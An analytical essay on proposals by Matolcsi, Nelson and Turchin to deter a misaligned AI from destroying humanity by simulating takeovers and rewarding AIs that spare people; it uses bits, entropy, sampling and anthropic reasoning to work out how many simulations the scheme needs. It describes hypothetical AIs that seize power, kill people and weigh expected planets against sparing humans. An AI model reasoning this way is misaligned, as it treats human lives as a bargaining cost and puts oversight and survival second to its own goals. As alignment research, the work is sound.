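# How many simulations it would take to deter a misaligned AI whose identity is unknown

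## The deal offered to an AI nobody can identify in advance

Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a way for civilizations that survive the arrival of advanced AI to protect civilizations that do not. The survivors would simulate worlds in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and would reward the AI if it left its humans alive. Here, a misaligned AI is one that can take over its world and whose goals differ from those its makers wanted. An AI that cannot tell such a simulation from reality has a reason to spare humanity even when its world is real. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. To carry it out, the survivors would have to provide the rewards without knowing which AI, with which goals, destroyed the other civilizations.

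In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations hardly ever simulate their own evolutionary history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The third follows if the first two are false, because simulated observers would then far outnumber observers in base reality, the physical world that is not itself a simulation. Rolf Nelson applied this kind of reasoning to AIs as early as 2007, but the most detailed proposal came much later.

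### The terms of the deal

David Matolcsi posted *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* on 29 September 2024 to LessWrong, an online forum devoted largely to rationality and AI. Matolcsi (2024) supposes that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, then spreads through space until it meets advanced aliens or the limit that cosmic expansion sets on travel. Humanity's descendants, the simulators, use a small part of their resources to create many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to build enormously larger successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they were not, the simulators could set aside physical planets under a false sky, let life evolve there and build its own AI, and watch through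 tiny robots.

When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators look at whether it then behaves in a way they approve of.

1. The AI stabilizes the situation and makes sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI. Otherwise it does the humans no harm.
2. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It steps in only as far as it must to stop them wiping themselves out with some new technology.
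3. It does this rewriting before it becomes much smarter or better informed, that is, before it could expect to find out whether it is in a simulation.

The AI has to commit to sparing humans while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it investigated first and decided afterwards, it would spare humans only in simulations. Once it has bound itself, it may conquer the rest of the universe. As its domain grows, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, since simulators would be unlikely to simulate so much, but the guardrail already in its mind will still bind it. Binding itself reliably is hard, because the AI has to solve much the same problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, and remarks that a prudent AI would want to solve that problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

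If the AI does all this, the simulators have their own superintelligent advisers check that the commitment will hold. Then they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in their own universe to use as it likes, with some constraints about not torturing sentient beings. Matolcsi would reduce the ten in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free. He would add ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not really object to.

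An AI can fail the test by harming the humans, or by putting effort into finding out whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself. For instance, it might build successors clever enough to see through the deception, or colonize so much space that the simulators would have to simulate a far bigger world. In either case the simulators stop it. They may not shut it down, but the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi keeps this outcome mild because he holds that every being the simulators create should end up glad of its existence, and because he doesn't want the offer to count as a threat, which a sophisticated AI might have a policy of ignoring.

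Nobody will have told an AI in base reality the terms of the deal directly, so it has to infer them. Matolcsi argues that this is a harder version of a problem the AI already met in training, where it learned to predict which actions humans would approve of. Now it has to predict what simulators descended from people like its makers would approve of. He wrote the post partly as evidence for such an AI, which might come across it and learn that some humans would honour the deal.

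### Why a paperclip maximizer would accept

Take the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, one that wants as many paperclips as possible. It values planets as raw material, and values the last planet as much as the first. Suppose there are nine simulated takeovers for every real one, and that from the inside they all look alike, so that the AI gives a probability of 0.9 to being in a simulation. Sparing humanity then brings it ten planets with probability 0.9 and costs it one planet, the Earth, with probability 0.1:

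0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 planets.

Refusing brings neither the gain nor the loss, so the AI accepts if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. With a probability *p* of being in a simulation, it accepts whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in eleven (about 9 percent). It can therefore accept even if it thinks a simulation is unlikely. These numbers are only illustrative. Matolcsi writes that ten "is obviously a made-up number", and a real AI may lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. But the simulators can take the AI's doubts into account when they choose how many simulations to run and how large a reward to offer in each.

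Some AIs would cooperate for a smaller reward. One that cares only about its own survival, or about finishing some large but limited task, gains little from an extra planet in base reality and could lose everything in a simulation. Matolcsi would ask more of such an AI. If it created a successor loyal to humanity, with a clause protecting the old AI, and handed over power, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only spared the humans, they would give it a one-in-two chance of surviving, and if it did not cooperate at all, at most a one-in-four chance. These terms require the simulators to know what the AI wants, which they can find out in a simulation because they have the AI there to study.

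### Who pays for whom

Matolcsi admits that his plan to "bamboozle" an AI contains no clever trick. People in worlds where things went well give up resources to rescue people in worlds where they went badly. He regards this as a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate and each act on a prediction of what the other will do. In the discussion under the post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it similarly. The survivors offer a larger fraction of their universe to the AI's goals, provided that the AI spends a smaller fraction of its own universe on theirs. Soares thought the simulations added nothing to this trade. Matolcsi replied that he would still run them, because the first AI to take over might not reason about distant trades but might still be swayed by the thought that it is probably in a simulation.

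The participants mostly look for these more fortunate worlds in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in a different world. This splitting happens everywhere, not only in laboratories. Each resulting history is called a quantum branch, and it has one past but many futures. A civilization that survives its AI and one that perishes may therefore have been the same civilization, with the same people, until their histories split. After that, the survivors have no practical way to see what happened to the others.

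Branches also differ in measure. Quantum theory assigns each branch an amplitude, a (generally complex) number α, and the branch's measure is the square of the amplitude's size, |α|². The measures of all the branches add up to one. If standard quantum mechanics gives the two outcomes of an experiment probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, both outcomes happen, and the second has twice the measure of the first. Nobody can feel how large their branch's measure is. Lev Vaidman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, remarks that he sees the same brightness and feels the same weight however tiny his measure may be. An AI would be no better at sensing the measure of its own branch.

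Matolcsi notes that simply counting simulated and original civilizations may make no sense if the universe is infinite, so people speak of the measure of situations instead. Saying that humanity survives in one percent of its branches means that the surviving branches have a total measure of 0.01, however many of them there are.

### Paperclips and gold obelisks

In 2022, two years before Matolcsi wrote, Soares published *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argued against the hope that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a share of the universe on game-theoretic grounds. A commenter asked whether people in nearby branches where humanity succeeds could trade with the AI here. Soares conceded, grudgingly by Matolcsi's account, that this might work, but gave several reasons for doubt. One was that different AIs would probably take over in different branches.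 Humanity might survive in one percent of them, while one percent end in paperclips, one percent in giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would have a hard time working out what killed their counterparts, and would have many AIs to trade with even if they wanted to trade.

The humans making the offer can't look up which goal the AI would have had, because no such AI won in their own history. A wrong guess seems to waste the whole offer, since an AI that wants obelisks gains nothing from a planet's worth of paperclips. They could divide the offer among all the goals on their list, but each share would seem to shrink as the list grew. Ten planets spread evenly over a thousand goals come to a hundredth of a planet each, and no AI would give up the Earth for that.

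Matolcsi first answered that the objection "doesn't even type-check" against the simulation proposal. In programming, an expression fails to type-check when it puts one kind of thing where another is required, which makes it meaningless rather than false. Soares was describing a trade in which the survivors make the goods themselves, so they have to know which goods to make. In Matolcsi's proposal, the simulators don't need to know what the AI wants, because they give it planets that it can turn into obelisks or anything else.

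This is correct about payment, but the simulators still have to guess which AIs to simulate. If they only simulate paperclip makers, an AI that knows it wants gold obelisks can infer that no simulator would have created it, so it must be in base reality and nobody will offer it ten planets. The humans on its Earth are then unprotected, however many paperclip makers passed the test. Matolcsi gave a further answer that relies on sampling AIs according to their probability, and Soares eventually withdrew part of his objection. Judging either the answer or the withdrawal requires a way to quantify the simulators' uncertainty.

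### Types, distributions and bits

An AI might use more than its goals to judge whether it is in a simulation. It might notice that its code has a structure no simulator would have thought of, or that the civilization that built it had an unlikely history. The relevant unit is therefore the AI type, which includes everything about an AI and its world that the AI could use to make this judgment. Two AIs with the same goal but recognizably different origins belong to different types.

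Let *P* be the true probability distribution over types of misaligned AI in base reality. If a certain type of paperclip maker holds half of the measure held by misaligned AIs, *P* assigns that type a probability of 1/2. The simulators have at best an estimate of *P*.

Ignorance of this kind has a standard unit, the bit. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of cases one can tell apart, so that ten bits separate 1,024 equally likely cases and twenty bits separate a little over a million. When the cases are not equally likely, learning that a case of probability *p* has occurred yields log₂(1/*p*) bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three for a probability of 1/8. The entropy of a distribution is the average of this quantity, with each case counted according to its probability:

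H(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(1/*P*(*x*)).

Suppose there were four types of misaligned AI. If they were equally common, the entropy would be two bits. If half were paperclip makers, a quarter obelisk builders, and the other two types an eighth each, it would be 1.75 bits, because a guess of "paperclips" would now be right half the time. Entropy can be low even when there are many types. If one type held 99 percent of the measure and a million others shared the remaining one percent equally, the entropy would be only about 0.28 bits.

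Nobody expects real AIs to come in only four types. If a type depended on a hundred independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way, its entropy would be a hundred bits and there would be about 10³⁰ types. Each additional detail of this sort would double the number. The simulators might be able to offer a prize of ten planets for each of four types, but not for each of 10³⁰. We therefore need to calculate the total resources the simulators would need, starting with whether that total has to grow with the number of possible AIs.

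## The cost of simulating every possible AI

Simulators who don't know which AI took over in other worlds could try to simulate every AI that might have. This plan grew out of Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal, although that proposal concerns a single AI whose goal everyone knows.

### One known AI

Nelson set out the idea in August 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He asked readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. In one, a friendly AI arrives in 2040 and all is well. In the other, a rogue AI arrives and wants to carry out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

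Nelson proposed making a widely publicized promise in advance. If the friendly AI arrived, in about 2050 Nelson would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He would run the copy until it believed it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it went ahead, he would shut it down before it could finish its calculation. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and found a harmless way to do the calculation, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and could not be sure that it was not the copy.

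That October, Nelson worked through a version with numbers. Alice and Bob both want to build a friendly AI, but only Alice can. Bob would mistakenly build a dangerous AI of a kind that mathematicians have already defined precisely. A coin toss decides which of them gets to build. Beforehand, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will also build Bob's AI and feed it exactly what it would have observed had Bob won. Bob's AI values a ruthless takeover at 1, a takeover that leaves people their freedom at 0.999, and being cut off at 0. Sparing people gives it 0.999 whoever won the toss, while ruthlessness gives it 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won, because it is then cut off. It therefore spares people if it thinks the chance that Alice won is greater than one in a thousand.

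The scheme relies on Alice knowing what Bob would have built, so even a threshold of one in a thousand can be hard to meet. Suppose Bob could have made any of 1,024 equally likely mistakes (ten bits of uncertainty), each producing a different AI, and Alice had the resources to simulate only one of them. An AI that estimated a one in 1,024 chance that Alice had simulated its kind would go ahead, because that chance is just below the threshold.

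Nelson seems not to have treated the possibility that the simulators would copy the wrong AI as one of the main dangers. He left it out when he listed six things that could make an AI impossible to deter, in December 2007. The list included an AI destroying the world before it thought about simulations, and an AI having goals that explicitly referred to things outside any simulation. A second proposal in the original post was more relevant to the problem. Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise he should have made in 2007 to have the most effect, and would then act as if he had made it. A friendly AI would no doubt choose better promises than a human could, but it would still have no record of an AI that never existed in its own history.

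### From one AI to all of them

In a later LessWrong discussion of Nelson's idea, a graduate student pointed out that even AIs that only wanted to finish a calculation could have many different goals. One might want the digits of pi, another large Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two), and another the digits of Euler's constant. The student could think of at least three more constants from their own research, and other mathematicians would have their own. A complete list would never end, because an AI that wants 401 decimal places has a different goal from one that wants 400, so anyone simulating "every possible AI" has to stop the list somewhere.

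*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), written partly for AIs to read, turned Nelson's proposal into a contest over which copies of a rogue AI have more measure, the simulated or the free. A friendly AI with a galaxy's resources would simulate each plausible rogue AI so many times that the simulated copies outnumbered the free ones. Turchin expected the friendly AI to win because it had more at stake. Being kind to humans might take a millionth of a rogue AI's resources, whereas a friendly AI would lose what it cared about most if humans died in other histories. The rogue AI would also have to decide early, while it was still weak and long before it could match a galaxy's computing power.

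These are good reasons to think that the friendly AI could commit more resources than any one rival, but whether it could commit more than all of them combined depends on how many there are. Turchin wrote of running billions of simulations for any plausible design, and thought that a galaxy-sized AI could do so "at a rather small cost", but did not estimate the number of designs. His simulators would switch off or punish an AI that failed the test and would not offer planets as a reward, so they would need only computing power. Matolcsi's simulators would need much more, because they reward cooperation and avoid threats.

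### Ten planets for each of 2¹⁰⁰ types

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post in 2024, a commenter called quetzal_rainbow estimated how many planets the simulators would owe. If it takes 100 bits to describe which misaligned superintelligence a civilization on Earth might produce, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The simulators need a simulation for each possibility and owe ten planets per simulation. quetzal_rainbow put 2¹⁰⁰ at about 10³³, which made the total 10³⁴ planets. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ protons and the Earth about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the universe has enough matter for about 10³⁰ Earths. On these figures, the simulators would need ten thousand universes.

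Two of the steps contain mistakes. The first is that 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, nearly eight hundred times smaller than 10³³. The bill is therefore about 1.3 × 10³¹ planets. The second mistake partly makes up for this. Dividing protons by atoms gives too many planets, because most of the Earth's atoms are iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, each with many protons and neutrons in its nucleus. The Earth contains about 3.6 × 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons in all, so the universe has enough matter for

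10⁸⁰ ÷ (3.6 × 10⁵¹) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁸ Earths.

At ten planets each, that is enough for 2.8 × 10²⁷ simulations, or about 2⁹¹. The simulators would now need about 450 universes instead of ten thousand, so they still fall short, but by only nine bits.

The bill doubles with each further bit:

| Bits needed to describe a type | Number of types | Planets owed | Share of the universe's matter |
|---|---|---|---|
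| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | less than a trillionth |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.04 percent |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 44 percent |
| 91 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 88 percent |
| 92 | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 times the whole |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 450 times the whole |
| 110 | 1.3 × 10³³ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 460,000 times the whole |

At 80 bits, the simulators would need only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources, but at 92 bits they would need more than the universe contains. Because the resources required double with each added bit, the exact assumptions about the simulators' wealth hardly matter. A universe with a thousand times as much matter would raise the ceiling by ten bits, to 101. Offering one planet instead of ten would raise it by a little over three bits, and offering a whole star would lower it to about 75.

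Real simulators would have far fewer resources than in the table. Cosmic expansion has already put most of the observable universe beyond anyone's reach, and Matolcsi meant to use only a small part of what humanity's descendants could get. Simulators using a millionth of the universe's matter could cover types of up to about 71 bits. Running a billion simulations of each type, as Turchin imagined, would lower that limit to about 41 bits.

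Simulators willing to rely on threats could go further, since a computer can run many simulations one after another. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Such a computer could run a million of these histories every second. If the simulators turned all the matter in the universe into such computers and ran them for a billion years, they could run about 9 × 10⁵⁰ histories, or roughly 2¹⁶⁹. This is an overestimate, because it ignores the energy needed and the extra work of simulating a superintelligence. Giving up the rewards would therefore raise the ceiling from 91 bits to at most 169 bits.

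Both figures are small for a description of an AI's goals, its code and the history behind it. A string of twenty letters has more than 2⁹¹ possible values, and a string of thirty-seven letters has more than 2¹⁶⁹. Nobody has shown that such a description needs more than 91 bits, and quetzal_rainbow's figure of 100 was only a supposition, but it would be surprising if the description fitted into a line of text. The conclusion therefore still holds under the corrected arithmetic for any space of AIs much larger than 91 bits, and the real space is probably far larger.

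Covering every possible type of AI also wastes planets, because a rare type requires as many as a common one. Suppose again that one type holds 99 percent of the measure of misaligned AIs and a million others share the rest. Covering them all would require ten million and ten planets, and all but ten would go to AIs that together account for one percent of the danger. Turchin had already moved away from a complete list when he asked future friendly AIs to simulate "the most probable" rogue AIs. Simulators who follow that advice need to know how probable each type is, but they no longer have to cover every type.

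### What the AI takes for granted

The number of simulations needed matters only if an AI would refuse the offer when the simulators could not run them all. quetzal_rainbow argued that it would. If the simulators used the entire universe to run 10²⁹ simulations, they would cover one in ten thousand types of AI. An AI would then put its chance of being in a simulation at 0.0001. At that chance, an offer of ten planets is worth a thousandth of a planet, so the AI would take the Earth instead. With the corrected figures, the simulators would cover about one type in 450 and the offer would be worth about a fiftieth of a planet, so the AI would still refuse.

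This reasoning compares the chance that the simulators happened to simulate an AI of exactly this type with the chance that such an AI exists in base reality. The first chance is small because there are so many types, while the AI treats the second as certain. Soares made much the same comparison elsewhere in the discussion.

A smaller case shows what this assumes. Suppose there are four equally common types of misaligned AI. One real AI takes over its world, and the simulators run one simulation of a type chosen at random. An AI finds that it wants to build gold obelisks. Reasoning as quetzal_rainbow did, it gives the simulators a one-in-four chance of having chosen an obelisk builder, treats the existence of a real obelisk builder as certain, and concludes that the odds are four to one that it is real. But the AI has counted the rarity of its type only against being simulated. Before it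 knew its own goal, the chance that the real AI would be an obelisk builder was also one in four.

With 100 bits, the AI makes the same one-sided adjustment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is the only reason the simulators seem to need 2¹⁰⁰ simulations. The adjustment would be right if the AI had known, before it looked at itself, that the one real AI had to be of its type. The many-worlds interpretation doesn't supply that knowledge. Under it, every type that physics allows will arise in some branch, but a type that is certain to arise somewhere can still have a tiny measure. Matolcsi replied to quetzal_rainbow that each of the 2¹⁰⁰ types has a measure of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in base reality as well.

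## The cost of sampling AIs in proportion to their probability

The simulators don't have to cover every type of AI if rare types are as rare among the simulations as they are in base reality. They can instead draw a few AIs at random, picking each type with the probability that it arises in base reality.

In the gold obelisks example, with four equally common types and one random simulation, there are sixteen equally likely pairings of a real AI with a simulated one. Four include a real obelisk builder and four include a simulated one (one pairing includes both). An AI that finds it wants obelisks therefore has even odds of being simulated, instead of four to one against. With a thousand equally common types, the odds would still be even, because a thousand of the million pairings would include a real obelisk builder and a thousand would include a simulated one.

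### A wheel with 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes

Matolcsi had already used this idea against Soares, in a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If the surviving humans can sample fairly accurately from the goals that human-made misaligned AIs would have, every AI knows that its goals are about as common among those the survivors reward as among those of the AIs that take over. The trade then works as long as the survivors hand over more planets than the victorious AIs give up, and the variety of goals makes no real difference. Matolcsi thought the sampling would be easy, because the survivors could simulate how such AIs come about. He was a little worried that he had got the argument wrong, since reasoning about acausal trade is hard.

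When quetzal_rainbow objected that no universe has the resources to run 2¹⁰⁰ simulations, Matolcsi answered that no single civilization has to. It can "just spin a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up. The wheel would be a random device driven by a quantum event, so on the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens in some branch. Each branch would simulate only one AI, but together the branches would cover every type. Each type's share of the winning measure would equal its share of the losing measure, so a type with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would be simulated in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the winning measure.

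Turchin reached the same conclusion in that discussion through an analogy with resurrecting the dead. In his analogy, an experimenter tries to bring back a particular person by filling a computer file with quantum random bits. The chance of producing the right person is one in 2ᴺ for some enormous N, but about 2ᴺ copies of the experimenter are trying the same thing in other branches, so on average one of them succeeds. If the branches agree to trade resurrections, everyone comes back somewhere, though almost never in a branch where someone was trying to revive them. Similarly, simulators who model the wrong AI have modelled one that another branch faces, and simulators in some other branch mistakenly model the AI that the first group had in mind.

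Turchin concluded that, at least to a first approximation, one can ignore the number of branches and consider only how likely humanity is to build an AI that shares its aims. Turchin put this at ten percent, give or take a factor of ten, and proposed offering ten planets of paperclips for every planet left to humans. With one simulation per world where humanity builds such an AI, that offer is barely enough, since the misaligned AI expects to gain 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet and lose 0.9. At one percent, the bottom of Turchin's range, the simulators would have to offer more than 99 planets. The mistakes will also cancel out only if they fall on each type of AI about as often as that type arises.

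### The odds for a single AI

The argument can be made exact. Take all the worlds in which someone builds an AI capable of taking over, and let their measures add up to one. The simulators' side wins in a share *w* of this measure. Each of the remaining worlds, with a total measure of 1 − *w*, has one real misaligned AI. A fraction *P*(*x*) of these AIs are of type *x*, so the real AIs of type *x* have a measure of

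(1 − *w*) · *P*(*x*).

Each winning world runs *K* simulations and draws the type for each one from the distribution *Q*. On average, *K* · *Q*(*x*) of them contain an AI of type *x*. Counting each simulated AI with the measure of the world that runs it gives

*w* · *K* · *Q*(*x*).

An AI of type *x* knows its own type but can't tell whether it belongs to the first group or the second. Its odds of being simulated rather than real are the ratio of the two amounts:

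[*w* · *K* · *Q*(*x*)] / [(1 − *w*) · *P*(*x*)].

A rare type has a small *Q*(*x*), but it also has a small *P*(*x*). In effect, quetzal_rainbow used 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for *Q*(*x*) but put 1 in place of *P*(*x*). If the simulators' distribution is correct, *Q*(*x*) equals *P*(*x*) for every type and the two cancel, leaving odds of

*wK* / (1 − *w*),

or a probability of *wK* / (*wK* + 1 − *w*). The number of types has disappeared, and so has the entropy of the distribution. An AI whose type accounts for half of all takeovers and one whose type accounts for a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ share of them should be equally confident that they are simulated.

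In a simple example from Matolcsi, evolved life in half of all branches builds an AI that shares its aims, and in each of those branches it runs two simulations of a takeover. A new AI knows only these two facts and that it was born into a civilization with only one planet. The odds that it is simulated are (½ × 2) / ½, or two to one, so it should give this a probability of 2/3.

The AI then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and its creator's name. Some of these facts may be very improbable. Suppose only one takeover in a thousand involves a creator with that name. Learning the name cuts the weight of the simulated AIs from 2/3 to 2/3,000 and that of the real ones from 1/3 to 1/3,000, so the odds are still two to one. By Bayes's rule, a fact changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the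 other. The AI can therefore learn a hundred bits of detail about itself without learning anything about whether it is in a simulation.

This works even if some types of AI are more common than others. Suppose 70 percent of misaligned AIs want paperclips, 20 percent want obelisks and 10 percent want corkscrews. Out of 1,000 worlds of equal measure, the simulators' side wins in only 100, and it runs three simulations in each of those.

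| What the AI wants | Real AIs | Simulated AIs (on average) | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 630 | 210 | 25 percent |
| Obelisks | 180 | 60 | 25 percent |
| Corkscrews | 90 | 30 | 25 percent |
| All | 900 | 300 | 25 percent |

In about 73 of the 100 winning worlds, nobody simulates a corkscrew maker, because the probability that three draws all miss a one-in-ten type is 0.9³ = 0.729. This doesn't change the corkscrew maker's decision, because it can't tell which worlds missed it and has to go by the average. With ten planets on offer and the Earth at stake, each of the three types expects to gain 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 planets by sparing humanity.

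For quetzal_rainbow's 100-bit AIs, sampling takes far fewer planets than complete coverage, which required 1.3 × 10³¹, or about 450 universes' worth. If the simulators' side wins in half of all worlds and each winning world runs two simulations, each winning world gives up 20 planets, and an AI of any type expects to gain 10 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3, or about 6.3 planets. The number given up would still be 20 if it took a thousand bits to describe an AI, but it does depend on how often the simulators' side wins. If only one world in a thousand won, each winning world would need about 2,000 simulations to restore the same odds and would give up 20,000 planets, which is still a negligible part of a universe.

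Sampling also gives more planets to the AI types that account for more of the danger. A type with 99 percent of the probability receives 99 of every 100 planets, however many rare types share the rest.

### If there is only one world

These calculations add up AIs across branches that all exist. Somebody who rejects the many-worlds interpretation can instead read *w* as a probability, with only one world that the simulators' side will either win or lose. Matolcsi told quetzal_rainbow that such a person shouldn't think in terms of acausal trade. That would leave the original proposal, which only requires the AI to believe it is more likely than not in a simulation. Whether it should believe this depends on what else the one world contains.

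The easy case is a world that contains both real and simulated AIs. To explain his view to Soares, Matolcsi imagined a universe with exactly two AIs, a paperclip maker and a corkscrew maker. One lives in base reality and the other in a simulation run by aliens in a distant galaxy. God tells both of them this and says that the simulated one will receive ten planets if it gives up one planet, while the real one will get nothing in return. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, although the aliens had never simulated anything like the real AI. If each AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, it expects to gain 10 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 4.5 planets.

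In such a world, running more simulations would raise the probability of being in one. According to *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), if one base reality produces N simulated ones, the inhabitants of all these realities should assign a probability of N/(N + 1) to being simulated. This is 1/2 for one simulation, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine, so later simulations add very little to the probability.

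The harder case is a world that can't contain both the simulated AIs and the real one. If the simulators' side wins, there are *K* simulated AIs and no real AI that took over. If it loses, there is one real AI and nobody to run simulations. The AI has to decide how its own existence should affect its estimate of which world it is in. Philosophers call this anthropic reasoning, and two rival principles give different answers.

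The first is the self-sampling assumption, which Nick Bostrom developed in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). It says that an observer should reason as if it were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in its "reference class", the group of observers to which it compares itself. The second is the self-indication assumption. LessWrong's wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* defines it as the view that an observer should reason as if it were randomly selected from all *possible* observers, each weighted by its probability of existing. Under this assumption, an observer's own existence is evidence for worlds that contain more observers.

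Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates the difference between self-sampling and self-indication with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Under self-sampling, the probability of heads is 1/2, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Under self-indication, it is 1/3, because only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads.

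The AI is in Beauty's position. A lost world with one AI corresponds to heads, and a won world with *K* AIs corresponds to tails. Under self-indication, the won world gets *K* times the weight, so the odds of being simulated are *wK* / (1 − *w*), as they were with many branches. Under self-sampling, with misaligned AIs as the reference class, existing as a misaligned AI is no evidence for either world, because both contain at least one. The AI therefore gives a probability of *w* to being simulated, whatever the value of *K*.

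In Matolcsi's example the probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is still more than enough. In the example with three types it falls from 25 to 10 percent, only just above the roughly 9 percent needed to make ten planets worth accepting. If the simulators' side had a five percent chance of winning, the AI would refuse ten planets however many simulations they ran, and they would have to offer more than 19 in each. The number of types still doesn't matter, because a randomly picked AI is of type *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) in a won world and *P*(*x*) in a lost one, and the two cancel.

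The odds of being simulated depend heavily on the choice of reference class, however. Suppose the class includes humans, and a won world contains a million times as many observers as a lost one because its people have spread through space. A random observer in the won world is then far less likely to be one of the few simulated AIs, and the odds of being simulated fall by a factor of a million. Now suppose the class contains only AIs of exactly type *x*. The AI could then be in a won world only if at least one of that world's *K* draws produced type *x*, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*(*x*))ᴷ. When the type is rare, this is very nearly *K* · *Q*(*x*), so the odds again depend on *K*. A 100-bit AI that compared itself only with exact counterparts would therefore calculate almost the same odds as it would under self-indication.

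If the other branches exist, the disagreement largely goes away. Won and lost worlds are then equally real, and self-sampling among all the misaligned AIs in them, weighted by measure, gives *wK* / (1 − *w*) again. So an AI needs to know whether the many-worlds interpretation is true if it reasons by self-sampling, but not if it reasons by self-indication. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about civilizations that might postpone their computing to the far future, similarly suggests that both principles may favour the view that we are simulations in that later era over the view that we are the sole early population.

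The simulators would benefit if every AI used self-indication, but Bostrom gave a well-known reason to doubt the principle. In his example, a "presumptuous philosopher" hears that physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. An AI that reasoned this way could become almost certain that humans had won merely because they had promised to run many simulations if they did. If they promised a trillion, the AI would put the odds at a thousand to one in favour of a human victory that had only a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand. A cautious AI might therefore distrust self-indication.

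### Judging the policy instead of the odds

Armstrong argues that an agent can decide what to do without choosing between self-indication and self-sampling. The decision depends on which rewards the agent counts as well as on the probabilities. Suppose the simulators run *K* copies of the same AI and pay each a reward of *R* planets. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what its own choice brings about, combines self-indication with a single reward. An evidential decision theorist, who treats its choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, can use self-sampling and count all *K* rewards. The causal theorist assigns a higher probability to being simulated, and the evidential theorist has more to gain if it is. Both spare humanity when *wKR* is greater than 1 − *w*, assuming that doing so means giving up one planet. Armstrong finds that these two combinations generally lead to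 the same decisions.

His own theory therefore works only with the probabilities that an outsider would give to each world. He describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent should follow the policy that does best as judged before it learns which situation it is in. An updateless AI of type *x* doesn't ask how likely it is to be simulated. It asks what would happen, on average over all the worlds that might have come about, if every AI of type *x* spared humanity. Writing *c* for what this costs a real AI, the answer is

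*w* · *K* · *Q*(*x*) · *R* − (1 − *w*) · *P*(*x*) · *c*.

If the simulators sample correctly, this becomes

*P*(*x*) · [*wKR* − (1 − *w*)*c*].

The probability of the type now multiplies both the gains and the losses, so rarity makes the total smaller but can't turn a good policy into a bad one. In Matolcsi's example, with ten planets on offer and one at stake, the bracket comes to 9.5 planets. For a 100-bit type, the whole expression is only about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁰ planets because an AI of this type is so unlikely to exist, but that is still more than refusing yields, which is zero.

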